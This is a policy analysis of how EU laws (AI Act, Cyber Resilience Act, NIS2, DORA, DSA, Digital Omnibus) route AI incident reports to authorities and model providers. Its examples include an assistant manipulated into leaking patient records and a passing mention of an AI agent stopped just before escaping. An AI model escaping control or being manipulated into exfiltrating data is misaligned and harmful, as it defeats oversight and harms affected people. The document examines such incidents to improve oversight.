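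For an API model, a cautious manufacturer would report the flaw to the model provider anyway, since only the provider can correct the model. But a voluntary report is easier to postpone than a legally required one. The draft recommends agreements in which cloud providers promise to handle vulnerabilities properly, and the manufacturer could add its own promise to report the flaws it finds. This should be easier to negotiate than the notification terms in the bank example, because a small manufacturer would be offering information rather than asking for it.

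### When the upstream duty begins

Article 13(6) does not apply until 11 December 2027. Under the Act's final provisions, reproduced by Prighter, only Article 14 and the chapter on the bodies that assess products apply before that date. Until then, a manufacturer may have to report an exploited flaw in an AI component to a CSIRT within 24 hours, even though the Act does not yet require it to tell the model provider.

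Products already on the market on that date must comply with the reporting duty in Article 14, but the rest of the Act applies to them only after a "substantial modification". This is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or its intended purpose. An assistant that went on sale in 2026 and received only routine security fixes could therefore remain outside Article 13(6) after December 2027.

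Few AI assistants change so little. An update that lets the assistant read a new kind of file or send messages through another service may increase the security risk enough to count as a substantial modification. It is harder to predict whether a change to the model would count. Under the draft guidance, a major change that a cloud provider makes to its own service is not a substantial modification of the product. A model provider could therefore replace the model behind an API without bringing the assistant under the Act. If the assistant's maker switched to another provider and sent users' data through new channels, the change would be more likely to count.

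### The platform's first months and open-source stewards

ENISA does not appear to have published any figures on reports received through the platform, and its FAQ, updated on 15 October 2026, gives no total. ENISA must publish a report on trends every two years, and the first is due by September 2028, 24 months after reporting began. The number of reports manufacturers have filed may not be public until then, and the trend report need not count those that involve AI.

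The platform was incomplete when it opened. It is available only in English and has no API, so manufacturers have to submit each notification through a web form, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Sources differ on whether the first version recorded when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw. On launch day, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reported that it did not, but another page on the same site lists the time of awareness as a required field. ENISA's October answers mention such a field but add that the platform did not yet use it to calculate deadlines and instead showed the second report as due 48 hours after the first.

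Open-source software stewards will have to report from 11 December 2027. These are organisations, such as software foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. Companies that develop and publish open-source software as part of their business can also be stewards. A developer that releases an open model for free and keeps maintaining it might therefore have to report exploited flaws, to the extent that it is involved in the model's development. A developer that supplies a model commercially under a licence too restrictive to count as open source would be an ordinary manufacturer and would have to report from September 2026.

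## How the AI Act hands reports to other regimes and what can come back

None of the four laws discussed so far names the AI Office as a recipient of incident reports. Article 73 of the AI Act separates the regimes further by excusing some providers of high-risk AI systems from most AI Act reports if another EU law already requires them to report.

### What Article 73 leaves to other laws

Under Article 73(9) of the EU AI Act, some providers of high-risk systems have to report only one of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident: infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. They do not have to tell the Act's authorities about deaths, injuries, damage to property or the environment, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This rule applies when the system is for a use listed in Annex III, such as electricity supply, credit scoring or recruitment,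 and the provider is subject to another EU law with "equivalent" reporting obligations.

Article 73(10) has the same effect for AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one. It names the EU's two medical device regulations rather than setting an equivalence test. If an AI tool misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death to the medical device authority. The AI Act would require a report only if the tool had also infringed fundamental-rights obligations, for instance by discriminating against patients of one ethnic group.

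Neither paragraph gives a reason, but the likely aim is to avoid double reporting, so that a grid operator in the first hours of a blackout does not have to describe it to several authorities on different forms. Violations of fundamental rights must still be reported under the AI Act because the other laws mostly do not require reports about them. Under DORA, for example, a bank reports how many clients were affected and how long the downtime lasted, but not how many applicants it refused because of where they live.

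As a result, the Commission may never learn of the other harms. Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, but this works only if someone has reported the incident to them under the AI Act. If the exemption leaves a death to another law, the death appears at best in that sector's files, which need not show that an AI system was involved.

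According to the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a manufacturer of lifts or toys with high-risk AI may have to report the same incident twice, under the AI Act and under product law. Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars and aircraft. The final text of the Digital Omnibus, from the Council of the European Union (2026), moves machinery to the same group as cars, so the draft guidance, which groups it with lifts, is out of date on this point. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to add matching requirements, including ones that reflect Article 73, to machinery law by August 2028.

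### An AI system that manages power supply

One of the draft's examples is an AI system that decides which areas lose power during a shortage. It uses a stand-in for household income, so it systematically cuts off poorer areas.

Suppose a grid operator built this system itself and a shortage occurs in January 2028, when the high-risk rules apply. The cuts leave 60,000 homes without power for nine hours. A patient dies when a home ventilator stops, and a substation transformer that will take years to replace is destroyed. The operator is subject to NIS2 and to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), an EU law on keeping essential services running.

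| Harm | Who receives a report | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against poorer areas | The national authority that enforces the AI Act, within 15 days | AI Act |
| Homes without power | The national authority for critical entities, within 24 hours | CER |
| The destroyed transformer | The same authority, as part of the same report | CER |
| The patient's death | The same authority, if the operator mentions the death | CER |
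| Any compromise of the operator's computer systems | The CSIRT or another cybersecurity authority, within 24 hours | NIS2 |

Without the exemption, the operator would also have had to report the transformer to the AI authority within two days and the death within ten days. The two-day deadline would have applied because the draft treats the loss of a substation that takes so long to replace as irreversible. The last row of the table may be empty, because a system that cut the power exactly as programmed has not obviously suffered a cybersecurity incident.

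If the operator in the example bought the system from a software company, that company is the provider and may have no reporting duty under CER or NIS2. As Article 73(9) is worded, the exemption does not apply and the company must report all four kinds of harm.

The draft interprets the exemption more broadly. It states that AI systems in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure require AI Act reports only about fundamental rights, because these sectors are subject to CER and NIS2. Under that reading, the software company would not have to tell anyone about the death or the transformer, although it knows most about what went wrong.

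Another passage in the draft supports the opposite reading. Under it, a provider that learns a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 should treat the disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act if the provider's AI system caused it and it is irreversible. This would achieve very little if the provider did not then have to report the incident. In any case, the wording of the Act should prevail, since guidance cannot remove a duty that the legislature created.

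A literal reading also has a problem, because the exemption would depend on which laws the provider is subject to and not on what those laws cover. Suppose a large company that reports under NIS2 as a cloud provider also sells software that ranks emergency calls. The software ranks a heart attack too low and the caller dies. NIS2 would not require a report, because nothing compromised the service. If the company could still use the exemption, it would not have to report the death under either law. A sensible reading would treat another law as "equivalent" only if it requires a report of the same harm, but neither the Act nor the draft defines the word.

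### An AI system that decides loans

In another of the draft's examples, a bank's AI model uses postcodes to assess loan applications and keeps rejecting people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. If the bank built the system, it must report the discrimination under the AI Act. Under Article 74(6), the AI authority for a bank's own financial services is normally its national financial supervisor. The supervisor must then inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, and notify the Commission.

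If the scoring system breaks down for three hours, the bank reports a major incident under DORA to its financial supervisor. One institution could therefore hold both reports. The draft also mentions CER and NIS2 in connection with banks, but CER exempts banks from its incident reporting, and banks follow DORA's reporting rules instead of NIS2's.

Some harm would probably not have to be reported under either the AI Act or DORA. If a wrong credit score stopped a family from refinancing its mortgage and the family lost its home, Article 73(9) would excuse the bank from reporting it under the AI Act, even if a regulator regarded the loss as serious harm to property. DORA would probably not require a report either, because the software was running as designed.

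The draft would also make fundamental-rights infringements reportable only if they interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale", so one unfair refusal would not count. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention scale. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action, which is a fair concern. But providers that benefit from the exemption only have to report fundamental-rights infringements, so a high threshold could leave them with almost nothing to report.

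A software company that sells a scoring system to banks is in the same position as the one that sells to grid operators. It is not normally a financial entity under DORA, so the Act's wording does not exempt it. The draft is confusing because it applies the exemption to AI systems that "are considered financial entities". The Commission presumably meant the provider, since a system cannot be a financial entity.

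Both examples stay with national authorities even if the same company developed the system and the underlying model. The AI Office has sole supervision of such systems, but the Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure systems and financial institutions' systems covered by Article 74(6).

### The missing final guidance

No final version of the guidance appears to have been published by early December 2026. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and in May 2026 its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page offered only the draft. The guidance has become less urgent because the high-risk rules were postponed to December 2027.

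The draft was unfinished. Several lists end in empty brackets, and the sentence that should explain when a provider must contact a product-testing body stops at the colon. More importantly, the Commission put off explaining how Article 73 fits with NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR until "a later point". It also left out model providers' reporting duty and referred them to the Code of Practice.

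### Whether the exemption reaches model providers

The exemption does not affect the separate duty that Article 55 places on providers of systemic-risk models. Article 73(9) and (10) limit only reports about high-risk systems, and Article 55 contains no similar limit. According to act legal's summary, the Commission's reporting form for these providers sets deadlines for reporting deaths, injuries and disrupted infrastructure, with no exception for sectors that have their own laws.

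If the grid operator had built its system on a systemic-risk model, the model's provider would therefore have to report the patient's death to the AI Office, even though the operator would not have to report it under the AI Act. The same applies to a company that develops both the model and the high-risk system. It sends its Article 73 reports to the AI Office, and the exemption in Article 73(9) still applies to them, but Article 55 would cover the harms that the exemption removes from those reports.

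The duty is much less useful if nobody tells the model provider, because the provider's ten days to report the death start only when it learns that its model was involved. A newspaper article about the blackout would probably not name the model the operator's software used, and the bank's requests to the model would not show how many applicants the bank had rejected.

Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell the system's provider about a serious incident. The draft gives it 24 hours to do so. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. No provision requires the system's provider to inform the company that made the model.

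Article 25(4) comes close to requiring the provider of a high-risk system to report incidents to the company that supplies its AI model. It requires a written agreement between the two, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement has to cover the information and help that the supplier gives the provider, but the Act does not require the provider to send incident reports in return. The supplier could ask for them, and would have good reason to.

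### Which laws let authorities pass reports on

Information could also reach the AI Office or the model provider through the authorities that receive reports under the four other laws. All four allow or require some sharing, but mostly with other cybersecurity, financial or product authorities.

| Law | Does it name the AI Office or model providers? | Is sharing with AI authorities a duty? | Main confidentiality limit |
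|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | No | No | Confidential information may go to other authorities only if NIS2 itself requires the exchange to work (Article 2(13)) |
| DORA | No | Only if a country's AI authority counts as a "relevant" public authority | Professional secrecy, unless EU or national law allows disclosure (Article 55) |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, but it names national AI Act authorities | Partly, for products that are high-risk AI systems | Protection of trade secrets and security interests (Article 63) |
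| DSA | No | No | Answers to the Commission's information requests serve only DSA purposes (Article 79) |
| AI Act | Yes, both | Yes, for incidents that companies report under the AI Act | Protection of trade secrets and security interests (Article 78) |

Article 13 of NIS2 requires EU countries to ensure, as far as possible, that their cybersecurity authorities cooperate with a list of others, including the police, data protection authorities and financial supervisors. The list doesn't name AI authorities because the EU adopted NIS2 about 18 months before the AI Act. It ends with authorities under other "sector-specific" EU laws, but the AI Act doesn't fit that description well because it applies across sectors. A CSIRT could still inform the AI Office by leaving out confidential details, such as the victim's name.

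NIS2 offers a better route to the model provider. It tasks CSIRTs with warning "relevant stakeholders" about threats, vulnerabilities and incidents, and they can treat a model provider as one. Under Article 12, if somebody reports a vulnerability to the CSIRT that coordinates disclosure in its country, that CSIRT must identify and contact the companies concerned. The article covers flaws in digital services as well as products, so it should cover flaws in a model that customers reach through an API. Such a model may fall outside the equivalent duty in the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 would not help with an incident that involved no vulnerability, such as an attacker's use of a working chatbot.

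**DORA.** The financial supervisor must pass details of a major incident to several named recipients and to "other relevant public authorities under national law". A country could decide that its AI authority is one of these, and the supervisor would then have to share the details with it. The AI Office would not receive the report this way because it is an EU body. Professional secrecy rules bar supervisors from disclosing confidential reports to anyone else unless a law allows it, and no provision of DORA allows them to tell a model provider that its API failure stopped payments at a bank.

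**The Cyber Resilience Act** is the only one of the four laws whose supervision rules refer to the AI Act's authorities. Under Article 52, the national AI authority also enforces the Cyber Resilience Act for products that are high-risk AI systems. CSIRTs must give national product authorities the information they need from manufacturers' reports, so an AI authority should receive some reports directly. The AI authority must also cooperate with CSIRTs and ENISA on the reporting duty. These rules will not matter before December 2027, and they leave out most ordinary office assistants, which are rarely high-risk.

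It is uncertain whether the AI Office would inherit this role for the high-risk systems that it alone supervises. The Council of the European Union's text gives the Office the powers of a product authority, but only to enforce the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act requires each CSIRT to inform the authorities of its own country. On a strict reading, a report about an AI company's own recruitment app would therefore go to a national authority that does not supervise the app under the AI Act.

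The AI Act requires national authorities and the AI Office to share the incident reports that companies make under it. Since July 2026, national AI authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights must also exchange information when either needs it for enforcement. An equality body that learned of the postcode problem from applicants' complaints could therefore alert the bank's supervisor even if the bank had reported nothing. Cybersecurity authorities have no comparable duty.

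Article 75(3) provides the most complete route for information about a case to reach a model provider. If a national AI authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office must reply within 30 days. In the loan example, the supervisor might want to know whether the bias came from the bank's data or from the model. The AI Office would learn of the case from the supervisor's request, and the model provider could learn of it from the Office's questions. The model provider's own reporting period might then begin. If the system's provider uses the exemption, however, usually only discrimination would start this process. An AI authority would not investigate a death recorded in the CER file unless it heard about the death some other way.

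### One authority with several roles

Some countries may avoid the problem by giving several roles to one institution. Italy's AI law of September 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, the country's main supervisor for the AI Act, and ACN also receives NIS2 notifications. Its staff could notice that a cyberattack involved a high-risk AI system without any formal exchange between authorities, though confidentiality rules still limit how they use the report.

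The Commission is in a similar position with platforms. The AI Office and the teams that enforce the DSA belong to the same department. Under a recital of the Omnibus, the DSA teams can ask for the Office's opinion when they examine a platform's risk assessment, and the authorities are to exchange views regularly.

The same recital restricts the use of documents, however. The Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". If X had given the DSA team internal test results for Grok, the AI Office could not base a case on them without X's consent. The limit also applies in the other direction, because Article 75a(8) restricts what the AI Office collects about AI systems to the purposes of the AI Act.

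Officials need not ignore what they have read, however. In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 competition case, the EU Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from one investigation as evidence in another but could open a new inquiry to check what it had learned. If the same reasoning applies here, the AI Office could use its own powers to ask xAI for the test results, and would need to know only that they existed.

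### Asking the model provider

The AI Office can also question model providers without waiting for another authority. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance with Article 55. Article 55 includes the duty to report serious incidents, so the Office can ask a company which incidents it knows about and why it did not report some of them.

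It could do this regularly, with a standard question every few months about cases that customers, victims or CSIRTs had brought to a company's attention. The answers would reveal incidents that the company had judged too small to report. The company could object that such a broad question is not necessary for checking its compliance, but that would be hard to argue about information it must already track and document.

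Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can request information only from the provider of the model, whereas the DSA's power to request information also covers other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement. The AI Office can invite the hospital, the grid operator or the bank to share its incident report, but cannot use Article 91 to compel it to do so. A model provider that never heard of the incident would have nothing to report.

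### Recorded use of these routes

No public record shows an authority forwarding a NIS2, DORA or Cyber Resilience Act report to the AI Office or to a model provider. In the best-documented case, the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI itself informed the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch point out. The Commission has not announced that its DSA team asked the AI Office for an opinion on Grok.

The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that these exchanges are not happening. The confidentiality rules that restrict them also keep them out of public view, so a CSIRT could have phoned a model provider without the public knowing. The routes for high-risk systems have also had almost nothing to pass on so far.

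## Proposals to connect the reporting regimes

Most existing routes between authorities depend on an official choosing to pass a report on. The main proposal to change this is the single entry point, an online portal where a company could file one incident report and have it count under several EU laws. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus bill. On the same day, it proposed a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus is still under negotiation, and national governments want to replace the EU portal with one entry point in each country.

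### How the Commission's portal would work

ENISA would build and run the portal. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, the portal would receive reports under five laws: NIS2, DORA, the GDPR, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) and eIDAS, which covers electronic identification and services such as digital signatures. The Commission left out the DSA and the AI Act.

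In the hospital example, the hospital currently has to report the theft of patient records separately to its CSIRT and, normally, to the data protection authority. With the portal, it would enter the facts once and both authorities would receive them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this principle "report once, share many". The hospital could later retrieve its entries and add to them as it learned more.

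Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* counts the Cyber Resilience Act as a sixth regime that the bill affects, probably for two reasons. ENISA could build the portal on the platform that already receives Cyber Resilience Act reports. When a manufacturer reports a severe incident under that Act, the report would also count under NIS2, to the extent that it contains the information NIS2 requires. This rule would not cover reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities. A company that sells an AI assistant and also falls under NIS2 as a cloud provider could therefore report some attacks once instead of twice.

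The portal would not change who has to report or why. The hospital would still have to decide whether the theft was significant under NIS2 and, separately, how much risk it created for patients under the GDPR. A bank would still have four hours to report an incident after classifying it as major. *EU policy update November 2025* (2025), from CENTR, the association of European country-code domain registries, notes that the Commission left every deadline unchanged except the GDPR's. *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* reports that financial market participants warned that a portal would not necessarily simplify their duties.

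The bill would also reduce the number of reports. A company would have to notify a data protection authority of a breach only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk, and it would have 96 hours instead of 72. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, supports both changes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, a company might not have to notify a data protection authority.

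ENISA would run the portal but could not read the reports in it unless one of the underlying laws gave it access. In February 2026 the Commission told governments that the portal might not need a central store of data, according to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Companies' secrets would be safer without a central store, but nobody at EU level could search the reports for the name of an AI model.

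ENISA would have 18 months from the proposed law's entry into force to develop the portal and test it for each of the laws it covers. The Commission would then assess whether the portal was reliable and confidential enough, and if it was not, could postpone the start to 24 months after entry into force. If the law entered into force on 1 July 2027, for example, companies would have to use the portal from 1 January 2029, or from 1 July 2029 after a postponement.

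According to the slides, the initial cost to ENISA would be €6 million, plus eight full-time staff and €500,000 for each additional law. Cost is therefore not a good reason to leave out the AI Act.

### What national governments changed

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the EU portal in March 2026. In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), they argued that CSIRTs help victims as well as collecting their reports. They said a company under attack needs help from people who know its sector and whom it already trusts, and feared that an EU portal would interfere with that help. They added that most organisations operate in only one or a few EU countries, so cross-border reporting is not a problem for them. Their most serious objection was that a system holding information on the weaknesses of organisations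 in 27 countries would be a valuable target, and that if it failed, reporting could fail in all of those countries.

The Commission had already answered some of these concerns. At a workshop on 4 February with more than 150 participants from EU countries, ENISA presented designs without central storage and designs that would connect existing national platforms to the portal. The Commission also promised that companies and national authorities would keep their direct contacts. These answers deal fairly well with the fear of a central database but less well with the fear of a breakdown, since a portal that stores nothing can still stop working or leak reports in transit. The bill would reduce but not eliminate the damage from a technical failure by requiring authorities to accept reports by other means while it lasts.

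The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, sided with the Commission. Its *Digital Omnibus* strongly supports an interoperable EU portal for the same five laws.

The six governments wanted ENISA to run only a website telling companies where and when to report. The Council's negotiators largely adopted this idea. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets out their version in detail.

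| | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where companies report | One EU portal | An entry point in each country |
| ENISA's role | Builds and runs the portal | Runs an information site, issues recommendations and develops open-source software that countries may use |
| One notification for several laws | Yes | Depends on how each country designs its entry point |
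| Reports across borders | Through the same portal | Countries must try to make their entry points work together |
| When companies must start using it | After 18 months, or 24 if the portal is not ready | Apparently within 30 months |
| AI Act reports | Not included | Not included |

ENISA's information site would not be allowed to receive, store or pass on any notification, or to collect anything that could identify a company or an incident. Countries would have a great deal of freedom over their entry points. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) explains a slightly earlier draft, which required each entry point to perform at least one of several core tasks, such as receiving notifications. The later draft drops this requirement, so a country might comply by setting up a system that connects its authorities, even if companies still have to fill in several forms.

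National entry points would probably cost more in total. The Commission estimates that a national platform for two or three laws costs between €150,000 and €1.5 million to set up and needs two to four staff. For 27 countries, that is roughly €4 million to €40 million and 54 to 108 staff. Countries that already have a platform would spend less, and France's NIS2 bill provides for a portal that serves four authorities. But a platform for five laws could cost more than the estimate.

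The Council draft goes further than the Commission on one point by requiring the Commission to compare the definitions, thresholds, deadlines and forms under the five laws within six months of the new law's entry into force. ENISA would then have until month 18 to write guidelines for aligning them. Differences between the forms are a major reason reporting is slow, so this could help companies more than a new website would, although guidelines alone cannot change a deadline set by law.

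### Where the negotiations stand

Governments expected to agree on a common position at the end of June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council took the bill off its agenda after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time. The Council reached a position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that it rejected an EU-level portal in favour of national ones. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the position also includes the EU information site, a more harmonised framework for notifications and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. The October position therefore matches the June draft in outline.

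It is less certain whether the AI Act is included. The June draft names the same five laws as the Commission did. But the title of another Council of the EU document, a draft negotiating mandate dated 21 June, adds the AI Act to the laws the bill would amend and drops DORA and eIDAS. The title does not show which articles would change, so the amendment to the AI Act may be unrelated to incidents. The title also gives the wrong number for the GDPR, so it is weak evidence about DORA too. Published summaries of the October position do not mention AI incident reports, which most likely remain excluded.

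The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the bill, and their joint draft report of 25 June includes cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November that talks with the Council could begin once the Parliament adopted its position. Members can still amend the draft report, so the Parliament could ask for an EU portal, the inclusion of the AI Act, or both.

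Legislators could also add the AI Act later. According to the June draft's preamble, future amendments to other EU laws should set the date from which companies use the national entry points. These would suit providers of high-risk AI systems, which mostly report to national authorities anyway. An EU portal would better suit model providers, which report to the AI Office, part of the Commission. But national entry points could also work for them, since the June draft would send certain eIDAS notices to the Commission through a national entry point.

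### What a shared portal would tell the AI Office

If the portal existed and the hospital had worked out that its AI assistant forwarded the patient records, the hospital might mention the assistant in its description of the attack, although no question covers AI. The CSIRT and the data protection authority could read that description, but the AI Office could not, because the portal would deliver reports only to authorities that already have a right to them.

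In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, called in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* for a portal that also covers the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, with one harmonised form. The association complains that differing deadlines force companies to send premature updates. The request makes sense for a company that must report under several of these laws. It would not help the AI Office in the hospital's case, because the hospital does not have to report under the AI Act.

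A field for the AI model would also be of limited use if the hospital could not fill it in. The hospital knows which assistant it bought, but perhaps not which model the assistant uses, and the maker may have changed models since the sale. It would be better to have fields for the AI product and its supplier, and to make the model optional. The AI Office could then ask the supplier, which does know the model. The Office could compel an answer only if the supplier provides the model itself or a system under the Office's supervision.

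| Change | What the AI Office would learn from the hospital's case | What the model provider would learn |
|---|---|---|
| A portal for the five laws | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Act reports added to the portal | Nothing, unless the model provider already knew and reported | Nothing |
| A field for the AI product or model | Nothing, unless it could see the answers | Nothing |
| The same field, with an automatic alert to the AI Office | That a named product or model may have played a part in a data theft | Whatever the AI Office's questions revealed |
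| A duty on the hospital and the assistant's maker to tell their suppliers | Probably a report from the model provider | That an attacker may have used its model to steal data |

The last change would have the largest effect because it would trigger an existing reporting duty. If the hospital told the assistant's maker and the maker told the model provider, the provider's five-day reporting period under the Code of Practice would begin, and the AI Office would receive a report from the company that can examine the model's records.

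Even the Commission's portal would not match reports from different companies about the same event, though it would let each company reuse its own report. In the bank example, it would not connect the bank's report on the stopped payments with any report from the model provider on the failed API. A shared reference number would be a simple fix. The model provider would receive the number when it files its first report and give it to its customers, including the fraud tool's vendor, which would pass it on to the bank. According to the Commission's slides, authorities plan to keep assigning case numbers, but each for its own use.

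Adding an AI field to the forms would not necessarily require another law. The Commission can already prescribe the content and format of NIS2 notifications, and the bill would let it do the same for CER. Under the bill's preamble, however, the other forms should follow the example of DORA's and have as few fields as possible. DORA's forms have no entry for AI, so if officials copy them, the forms under the other laws will lack one too.

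### Proposals from outside the Digital Omnibus

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria in eight groups. These cover, among other things, the AI model, the harm, the economic context and the task the system was performing. The framework is meant to make incidents comparable between countries with different laws. It does not oblige anyone to report, and a hospital in the first hours of an attack could not work through 29 criteria. But officials could add two or three of them to the EU's forms, which would also partly achieve the international alignment that DIGITALEUROPE wants.

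In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examine nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to find lessons for the United States. They distinguish seven design choices, including who reports, who receives the reports, whether near misses count and what happens after a report. They also discuss how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. American pilots, for example, can report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate aviation and removes identifying details, instead of to the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences.

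This distinction is awkward for the AI Office because it can fine the companies whose near misses it most wants to hear about. A model provider that stops an agent just before it escapes has little reason to report it voluntarily. ENISA cannot fine model providers, so it would be better suited to receive such reports, and it could share anonymised lessons with the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus would not give ENISA this role. Under both versions, the voluntary reports that NIS2 already allows would go through the entry point, but a CSIRT or another national authority would still receive them.

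In its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission foresees that the EU will have the capacity to evaluate AI models by 2027. The evaluators could also use incident reports to reproduce an attack and check whether it works on other models.

Victims could not answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena raised about OpenAI's test, whatever fields were added to their reporting forms, because only the developer knows the answers. Arnold and Llerena proposed covering unreleased models, and the EU equivalent would be to settle how far the AI Act's exemption for research and testing goes.

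The duty to report flaws in components under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act is a partial precedent for a duty to tell model providers about incidents. Legislators could extend it to cover incidents as well as flaws, and to include models that customers access through an API. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's June draft does so.

### Objections to wider sharing

Companies already complain about how many reports they have to write during an emergency, and a question about AI would add to that work. This is a good reason to leave the question out of the 24-hour early warning, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the final report, which is due weeks later and already has to explain the cause. A notice to the AI assistant's maker could be even shorter, because the maker needs only the time of the event and a description of what the assistant did.

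The AI Office might also receive too many reports of little value. If every form had a box for AI, cautious companies might tick it whenever they were running a chatbot, even if it had nothing to do with the incident. The DORA figures suggest that the volume would be manageable, at least in finance. Third parties caused fewer than three major incidents a day in 2025, and only some of those can have involved an AI company. A reference number would also let officials group the reports that different banks file about one outage. NIS2 covers many more organisations, so the AI Office would probably need a higher threshold there, such as a suspicion that the AI product itself had failed or that an attacker had manipulated it.

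Confidentiality is harder to deal with, because a hospital's report may describe an unrepaired weakness in its network, and a bank's may name clients or suppliers. The six governments' warning about trust also applies here, because companies might write less if they knew more officials would read their reports. But the AI Office does not need the whole report. An alert could give the product, the date, the type of harm and the authority that holds the file, without naming the victim. The AI Office could then ask that authority for more if the case looked serious. A CSIRT may already be able to send such an alert under NIS2, but legislators would probably have to add an express permission to DORA.

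An alert without the victim's name would be less useful to the model provider, which may need an account or at least an exact time to find the relevant requests among millions. The hospital or the assistant's maker can supply those details directly, since each can decide what to reveal about its own systems. This is another reason to prefer a supplier notice to a chain of authorities, though the assistant's maker might hesitate to admit a failure to a company it depends on.

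The cause of an incident is often uncertain in the first days, and sometimes it is never established. A company might blame the AI to distract from its own weak passwords, or name the wrong model because its supplier divides requests between two. A false accusation could harm a model provider if it leaked. To allow for this, the forms could include fields for what the company suspects and how it knows, and the company could correct its answers later, as banks already can under DORA. A mistaken report would also be fairly easy to check, since the model provider can search its own records for the requests in question, which it cannot do for an attack it has never heard of.
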